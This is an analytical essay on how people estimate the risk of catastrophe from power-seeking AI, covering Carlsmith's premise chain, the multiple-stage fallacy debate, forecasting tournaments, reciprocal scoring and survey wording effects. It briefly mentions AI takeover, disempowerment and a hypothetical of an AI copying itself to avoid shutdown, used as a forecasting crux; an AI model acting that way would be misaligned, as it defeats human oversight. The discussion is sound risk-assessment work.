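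Smaller disagreements also compound. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a factor of more than 100, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise. Timelines, alignment and disempowerment together account for a factor of about 40, and the other three premises for less than three. The superforecasters differ from Carlsmith mainly on the last three premises, where their answers multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Their first three answers multiply to twice his, so they thought it more likely than he did that people would build such systems and find them hard to align.

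Most of that gap concerns whether people would notice failures and correct them in time. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares doubted that there would be much warning. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so development could pass through that range quickly. He expected people to waste any warning they did get, just as he expected governments to do little about laboratory research on dangerous viruses after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had changed the nuclear industry. He thought that an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans, and perhaps to threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed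 that such an event might have this effect but thought it was unlikely to happen.

Part of the spread comes from disagreement about values. Aschenbrenner put only 50% on the catastrophe premise because uncorrected AI systems might have values close to human ones, or better. Tarsney thought that in some of these scenarios people should have handed over power voluntarily. The superforecasters' median for this premise was 40%. Carlsmith moved slightly towards their overall view but gave less weight to their answer on this premise, because a good record of predicting events does not make someone an authority on which futures are worth having.

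Two people can also reach the same total for different reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace doubted that the technology would come by 2070, while the engineer doubted that it would do serious damage. If both became certain that the technology would exist by then, and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to just 2.5%. Publishing only the totals would have concealed this difference, which is probably the best argument for publishing the steps.

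### Whether long chains push estimates down

The dispute over this method is whether people can give the right probabilities to the steps in a long chain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks they usually can't, and calls the resulting error the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

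Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate the probability of a late stage without fully imagining a world in which all the earlier ones have happened. Someone who had watched Trump win for months would have revised their whole picture of the election, but it is hard to revise it that far when only imagining those wins. People also forget that the outcome may be possible without every stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding enough stages can make almost any outcome look improbable.

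Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give answers around one half, and the product will be near

1 / 2ⁿ

Giving every step a probability of 50% produces a total of 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the format. A long chain gives a high total only if its steps are very probable. Carlsmith's average (the sixth root of his product) is 61%, and a total of 77% requires an average of 96%. Small amounts of caution also compound. If the right value for all six steps were 95%, the total would be 74%, but someone who lowered each to 85% would get 38%.

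Carlsmith had foreseen part of this problem. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he chose the new numbers to agree with the old ones. He also restated the premises as reasons for optimism, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that in this version humanity is safe if any one of several things goes well, so the same habit of giving moderate answers produces a high chance of survival. Soares listed other conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

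Both lists cover the same uncertainties, but Carlsmith multiplies the conditions for catastrophe and Soares the conditions for avoiding it, so it matters whether each condition is truly necessary. Soares's are doubtful, because a fairly easy problem might not take 20 years to solve. Carlsmith's damage and disempowerment premises are more clearly necessary, since it is hard to describe an AI takeover without them. His incentives premise is less clearly so because, by his own account, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. But Carlsmith told Soares that he did not think such exceptions made up more than half the risk, and if he is right, including them would at most double his figure.

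The argument about imagining earlier stages seems stronger to me than a complaint about missing routes, because it applies even if the list of routes is complete.

If several steps share a cause, learning that the first few came true should make the rest much more likely. Carlsmith accepted this, and said he was considering a higher probability for disempowerment because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also be worlds where people lose control. He suggested that very fast progress or a generally incompetent response could link the steps. Yudkowsky being right about AI in general could also link them, because several of Carlsmith's estimates would then be too low.

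Not everyone accepts that the method is at fault. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had looked for other routes and found no important ones. He wanted to see more cases, including any in which the method had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy. Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

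Listing alternatives can cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. Someone who finds 3% a more natural answer for each will put the total at 30% instead of 10%. Estimating the total without splitting it up can also mislead, because people can overlook how many separate things have to happen in a single vivid story. Carlsmith had some of this concern about his own scenario, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

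### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have tested parts of this dispute, though never on questions like Carlsmith's. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, start from the finding that people often overestimate the chance of several things all happening. In their first experiment, people with more experience of the separate events gave estimates that tracked the true probabilities better, but they still overestimated. This supports those who distrust judging a scenario as a whole instead of step by step.

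Splitting an estimate into parts can improve accuracy, depending on the problem. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two published studies in which people estimated a value either directly or by multiplying parts. Splitting helped on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. The risk from AI is uncertain and may well be extreme, so it resembles the nine more closely. However, nobody can check Carlsmith's answer in the way the researchers could check those.

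In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, giving probabilities either directly or through conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the test. The researchers think combining cancels random errors and tempers overconfident answers. This benefit may not extend to a long chain of multiplied probabilities. A common way to combine conditional probabilities is to take a weighted average, as Ord and colleagues did for sound and flawed safety arguments, and the result lies between the numbers averaged. Multiplying six probabilities instead gives a result lower than any of them.

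A structured method does not always make judgements more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy*, analysts who used a formal technique for weighing competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than analysts who used no particular method. Both groups showed *unpacking effects*, in which describing an event as a list of possibilities changes the probability that people give it. Correcting the analysts' probabilities statistically afterwards worked better than the technique. A procedure that began by making each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another cut the average error by 61%.

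For AI risk, the only comparison available is between people's direct estimates of the total risk and the product of their estimates for each step. Froolow, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 people with an interest in the subject for both. Their direct estimates averaged 23%, and the product of their average estimates for the steps was about a fifth lower. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the direct average was 39% and the product was about a quarter lower. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, compared with their overall estimate of 1%, although the steps' medians need not multiply to the median total.

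The product is lower than the direct answer every time, as Soares would expect, but the gap is usually much smaller than the differences between people. The comparison also doesn't show whether the product is too low or the direct answer is too high. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reviews the research on multiplying steps in this way, and the claim in its title seems fair.

### Adding uncertainty to every step

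Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, but he could have expressed uncertainty about it, for example by saying that alignment was probably easy but might be extremely hard. Froolow examined how such uncertainty across all the premises affects the final estimate. The essay was an entry in a contest about the risk once advanced AI exists, so it drops the timelines premise and the 2070 deadline. It also adds a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. The probabilities come from the survey of 42 people.

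Froolow combined the answers into a large set of synthetic forecasts, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed. The headline estimate was 1.6%. More than half of the probability fell on worlds where the risk was below 3%, about a third on worlds where it was below 1%, and about 8% on worlds where it was above 35%. Low-risk combinations outnumber high-risk ones because the product is high only when every value is high.

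A made-up example shows how much then depends on the choice of average. Suppose there are six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the steps are independent, the possible results are:

| Steps at 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.008% |
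| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |

The median risk is 0.07%. The mean is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, more than twenty times higher, and over half of it comes from the top row. Now suppose that one underlying fact decides all six steps, so that they are either all 0.9 or all 0.1. Nothing has changed in any single step, but the mean becomes

(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2 ≈ 27%

Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention usually needs the mean. If 640 unrelated dangers each fit the independent version of the example, about ten would end in catastrophe on average, which is 1.6% of them. A calculation using the median would give fewer than one. The median correctly describes the typical danger, but most of the harm comes from the few that are not typical.

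Froolow's 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, which is calculated by converting each of *n* probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the *n*th root, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%, about six times as high. Commenters objected that using the geometric mean leads to bad decisions about bets. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Somebody who took many such bets would win a quarter of them, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss makes an average profit of $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only 9%, at which the same bet appears to lose an average of $11.

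The geometric mean is arguably a good way to pool forecasts from several people, and Froolow's data came from a survey. One commenter therefore proposed using the geometric mean to combine people's answers to each step, and the ordinary mean for the remaining uncertainty. Froolow replied that both averages were defensible and that the argument over them mattered less than the spread of results. This is hard to accept for the 1.6% estimate itself, because changing the average alters it more than most disagreements about AI would.

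Treating the steps as independent matters as much. Combining one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment loses any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic about both. Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a usable number for every premise in the table, not counting Soares, who supplied his six numbers as a quick check on a shorter version. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the results gives 11.2%. The second figure is higher because reviewers who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others.

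The geometric mean of the same nine totals is sensitive to one very low answer. Including Thorstad's total lowers it from 5.2% to 1.3%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 12.6% to 11.2%. The ordinary mean is more sensitive to high answers, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's totals account for nearly three-quarters of it.

Some commenters questioned whether a spread of risks means anything, since someone who gives a 40% chance to "the probability is 70%" and a 60% chance to "the probability is 45%" has an overall probability of 55%. A 10% risk could likewise be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of near-certain disaster, and the single figure does not show which. The spread is useful when somebody can find out which case is real before deciding what to do, so Froolow recommends research into questions such as whether alignment will be easy.

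How much such research could change the estimate depends again on whether the steps are linked. In the example with independent steps, a study that settled one of them would change the mean risk from 1.6% to either 2.8% or 0.3%. If all six move together, the same study would change it from 27% to either 53% or one in a million.

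## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's six premises put the total risk at 1%, compared with his 5%. Superforecasters had already given lower estimates than specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers included the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the first superforecasters. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups would agree after months of argument, and whether there was a workable way to reward forecasts about events decades away.

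### Four rounds of forecasting

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or extinction risk in general. Two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third helped when they disagreed.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers, and describes the early rounds. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then formed separate groups, and everyone forecast again. In the third round, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, and the members debated the questions and submitted new individual forecasts. In the fourth, teams read one another's arguments before a final update.

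The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". The organisers paid for accuracy and persuasion, with bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. On the questions about extinction, the organisers used how well people predicted others' forecasts as a substitute for accuracy.

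### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, she can expect a score of

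0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.160

If she reports 5% instead, she can expect 0.183. No report gives a better expected score than the honest one, so she has a reason to say what she believes. But scoring a forecast requires someone to learn the outcome. A forecaster who gives a low chance of extinction by 2100 would wait most of a century for a good score, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to pay a forecaster who had expected it.

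*Reciprocal scoring* scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts are in.

In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all expect zero from one another, nobody gains by doing the work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, they have to work hard too, because a lazy answer won't match hers. This assumes they expect careful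 work to lead everyone to the same number.

That condition, a shared prior, is a lot to ask on the subject of extinction. The mathematical version of the argument shows what happens without it. A forecaster cares to some extent about the truth and to some extent about the prize, and her best report is

report = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

where *α* is the weight she puts on the truth and *π* the weight of the prize. If she thinks that other careful people will reach her own conclusion, the two quantities are equal and she reports what she believes. Take instead a specialist who believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She would report

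(1 × 20% + 3 × 4%) / 4 = 8%

In the model, a larger prize makes people work harder, but it also moves a dissenter's report closer to the answer she expects everyone else to give.

One remedy, recommended in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), is to pair each long-range question with a second one about what other forecasters will say. The specialist can then give 20% as her own estimate and 4% as her prediction of the others' answers, and the organisers score the 4%. She no longer has a reason to move her own estimate towards theirs, but no money depends on whether the 20% is accurate.

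Private knowledge causes a related problem, since a forecaster has no incentive to use something that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues expected this to matter little in large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning works less well for a virologist's sense of which experiments are alarming, because it is built up over years in a laboratory and other people can't look it up. Karger and colleagues suggested anonymous teams, visible contributions to the discussion, and more than two teams to discourage laziness and collusion.

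The researchers also tested reciprocal scoring. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, whose chance of a $100 bonus depended on closeness to the real outcome, closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or luck alone. The median scores were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the luck group, on a scale where lower is better and one unit is the spread within the luck group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcome.

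This is good evidence that the incentive works for short-range questions, but the conditions were favourable. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, points out that participants were predicting people more skilled than themselves, which gives a stronger reason for honesty than predicting equals does. Participants could also look up last week's oil price and expect the superforecasters to do the same, but no equivalent figure exists for extinction.

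The review also describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues on a simpler scheme that pays people when their reports agree in certain ways. Over repeated rounds, players learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and they became less truthful than a group on fixed pay. Their game was much easier to exploit than a tournament with long written arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone gamed the tournament. But it would be hard to detect subtler coordination, in which everyone guesses the respectable answer.

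### What the two groups predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. The tournament counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of at least 10% of humanity as a catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
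| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The two groups were closer on catastrophe than on extinction. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide, but on that basis experts expected about three in ten catastrophes to end in extinction (6% out of 20%), and superforecasters about one in nine (1% out of 9%). As with laboratory accidents and nuclear war, much of the difference between extinction estimates comes from judgements about how likely a very large disaster is to kill everyone.

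The institute reported that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As ratios, their disagreements about extinction from the two causes are almost the same size, so the dispute may have less to do with AI in particular than the institute's finding suggests. The ranking of risks also differs between sources. Superforecasters put extinction from engineered disease at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe rather than extinction, and his figure for engineered pandemics is about 33 times his figure for nuclear war.

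A median also hides disagreement within a group. The published 95% intervals for extinction show how precisely the survey estimated each group's median, not how much individuals disagreed or how unsure each of them was. They can make each group look more united than it was, because the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about five times the bottom for experts on extinction risk in general.

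The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, so it does not establish that the people who understood others best were also right about extinction. Suppose that the median forecast is 1% and that everyone assumes other people think as they do. Someone who believes 0.01% will miss the median by about one percentage point, and someone who believes 30% will miss it by 29. If the score is the squared distance, the second error counts more than 800 times as much, though neither person has shown any insight into other people's views or into extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had described such measures as "imperfect proxies", to be trusted only where they have a demonstrated link to real outcomes. They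 reported a strong link on short-range questions, but nobody can yet check for one on long-range questions.

Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered disease and nuclear war. The mechanisms have little in common, so knowledge of any one of them can't easily explain the pattern. A general belief could explain it, such as the belief that civilisation is fragile or that a determined adversary would find the last survivors. So could a habit of using larger numbers for unlikely events. A survey of the public run alongside the tournament found that the answer format alone could change estimates enormously, and nobody knows how much the format affected the participants' estimates.

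### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their forecasts much, although they could earn money by persuading others. Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have led the two groups to agree on good predictions, but that in most categories this did not happen.

Some of the reasons are mundane. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant reported spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Teams had a dozen or so mostly anonymous members, and much of what they wrote was hasty. Another participant doubted that such complicated subjects could be dealt with in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Dropout was 51% among the experts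 and 19% among the superforecasters, so many arguments had nobody left to defend them.

The dropouts also changed the makeup of the expert group. One commenter suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so to high estimates. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority. The experts' median therefore can't be assumed to match what AI researchers or virologists in general believe. These ties don't make the experts wrong, since people who think a danger is serious have reason to join a movement that works on it.

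Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The article argues that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing faint clues about the future like good Bayesians, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports their existing view, and do so more freely when the forecast is too distant to embarrass them.

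The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Many people who fear AI expect it to cause little harm until it becomes much more capable than humans, and then a great deal. Someone with that theory should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is a plain error, but someone who, like Carlsmith, mostly discusses AI risk with worried colleagues could easily make it without having distorted any evidence about AI.

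### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The institute now counts 172 questions instead of 59, probably because many of the originals had several parts. That September it published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which reports how accurate both groups' forecasts had been.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

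| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are stronger grounds for trusting the experts if they are independent evidence. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the full set of results about 65 times more likely on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. But the same general improvement in AI contributed to all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 24.6 / 9.7, or about 2.5. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then give the experts a weight of 72% on questions about the pace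 of AI.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse.

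Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule.

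The superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years, many of them about politics and economics. On three-year questions about technology, they had no visible advantage over people who knew the field, which weakens the case for preferring their estimates for 2100. The medians' success doesn't guarantee accuracy for 2100 either, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that most people share, like the one about AI progress.

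The more direct test was whether accurate forecasters held different views on extinction from inaccurate ones. They didn't. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero. One reading is that skill over three years has nothing to do with skill over eighty. Another is that 38 questions are too few to tell who is skilled. Suppose that the true correlation between skill and beliefs about extinction were 0.3, and that luck produced three-quarters of the variation in scores. The data would then show a correlation of only

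0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

which is about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The Forecasting Research Institute draws a suitably limited conclusion, that accuracy so far says little about whose long-range estimates to believe.

Evidence from outside the tournament doesn't settle this either. A commenter under the announcement named a few forecasters and forecasting groups with outstanding recent records who put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that they may have noticed this pattern because they share the same view. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

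### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single subject, AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and had earlier commissioned Carlsmith's report, suggested many of the concerned participants. This kind of study, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, is called an *adversarial collaboration*.

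The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments in the project.

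Bayes' rule shows how small these changes are. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, which is about the effect of evidence only slightly more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't, or the reverse. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence roughly 200 times more likely in the first case than in the second.

The two groups' disagreement about the risk does not seem to come from misunderstanding, since each could summarise the other's arguments well during the project and afterwards. They also largely agreed that the technology would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress therefore damage the sceptics' position less than they seem to, although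 faster progress would leave less time to respond to any danger.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The gap nearly closed, but because both the period and the outcome had changed, it is unclear which change mattered more. Many sceptics considered even their own low estimates of extinction risk worryingly high.

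### Questions that would change people's minds

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. Each person estimated the chance that a question would resolve "yes", and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the project's data archive, gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3% and thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the question has no value as a crux for her.

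An invented example shows why good cruxes are hard to find. Two people consider whether, before 2030, testers will catch an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.05% |
| Concerned | 50% | 20% | 24% | 16% |

In each row, the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one. For the sceptic, 0.1 × 0.55% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.1%. The gap between the two people is now 19.9 percentage points. A "no" would shrink it to about 16. A "yes" would widen it to more than 23, even though the sceptic's estimate would rise more than fivefold, because that rise is only 0.45 percentage points. If both people gave "yes" the same chance, the average gap after the answer would be the same as before, so a question can be expected to bring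 them together only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

In the real project, one of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities. The institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair, or roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes, as were many measures of AI progress. The two groups also had different concerns, so an answer that changed one side's view would often not change the other's. The concerned group's best questions were about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

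### Different priors or fixed commitments

On a charitable reading, the participants in both studies began with different but defensible beliefs about how the world works. In the collaboration, sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Choosing between these facts about the past is a choice of reference class, like the one between all high-containment laboratories and Fouchier's own. Two people with such different priors can reason well for eight weeks and remain far apart, particularly if they mostly exchange arguments both have already heard. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI in Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise looks for the source of disagreement in the two sides' premises.

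The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, since people who expect a break with history need a theory to explain it, while their opponents can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people chosen for good judgement is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is too weak. The 2025 results for AI weaken this last point, because the sceptics did not show good judgement there.

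The less charitable account is that people hold these views for reasons that evidence does not affect, such as loyalty to a group, temperament, or the wish to have been right. Two findings fit this account better than the first. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the project's arguments, and one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but if everyone is waiting for everyone else, a group can hold a position long after its members' own reasons for it have weakened.

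Both of these accounts predict the failure to agree, so it does not decide between them. The collaboration's participants wrote down in advance how far each crux would change their estimates, which could help. Suppose 2030 arrives without the dangerous abilities that the concerned group had in mind. Someone who promised to go from 20% to 16% and does had a different prior and was honest about it. Someone who stays at 20% and explains why the test was never the right one is defending a commitment, as is a sceptic who sees the abilities appear and does not change their estimate.

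## How wording and choice of respondents change survey answers

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 US college graduates about the same dangers. When it asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

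The institute then asked the same sample to estimate the risks by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These answers are lower than the earlier percentages by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

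### What the two versions can separate

The institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so it tested only two of the four possible combinations.

| Answer format | No examples | Examples that include very rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tested |
| 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Either change could have lowered the answers. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. The examples may have acted as *anchors*, numbers that people see before answering and then stay too close to. The median answer of 1 in 15 million fits this explanation because it is near the example of 1 in 10 million for a future president.

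Many respondents may have had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction is possible but very unlikely. A 0.1% chance sounds small, while the same chance written as 1 in 1,000 sounds fairly large. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" would then choose a number that looks small on whichever scale the survey offers.

Testing the two missing combinations of answer format and examples would show how much each contributes. One survey could keep the percentage box but give the risk of death by lightning, 0.0003%, as an example. Another could keep the "1 in X" format but show only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Respondents' wish to say "very unlikely" is harder to isolate because it affects answers through both the format and the examples. Asking people whether extinction is more likely than death by lightning, without asking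 for a number, might help. The order of the questions should also vary, because the percentage question came first and people reconsidering their answers could explain part of the fall in estimates.

The lower answers are not necessarily closer to what people believe. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes is well below Ord's 1 in a million for asteroids alone, though his figure is for existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone. Comparisons between dangers changed much less between versions than the figures themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first version and 50% in the second.

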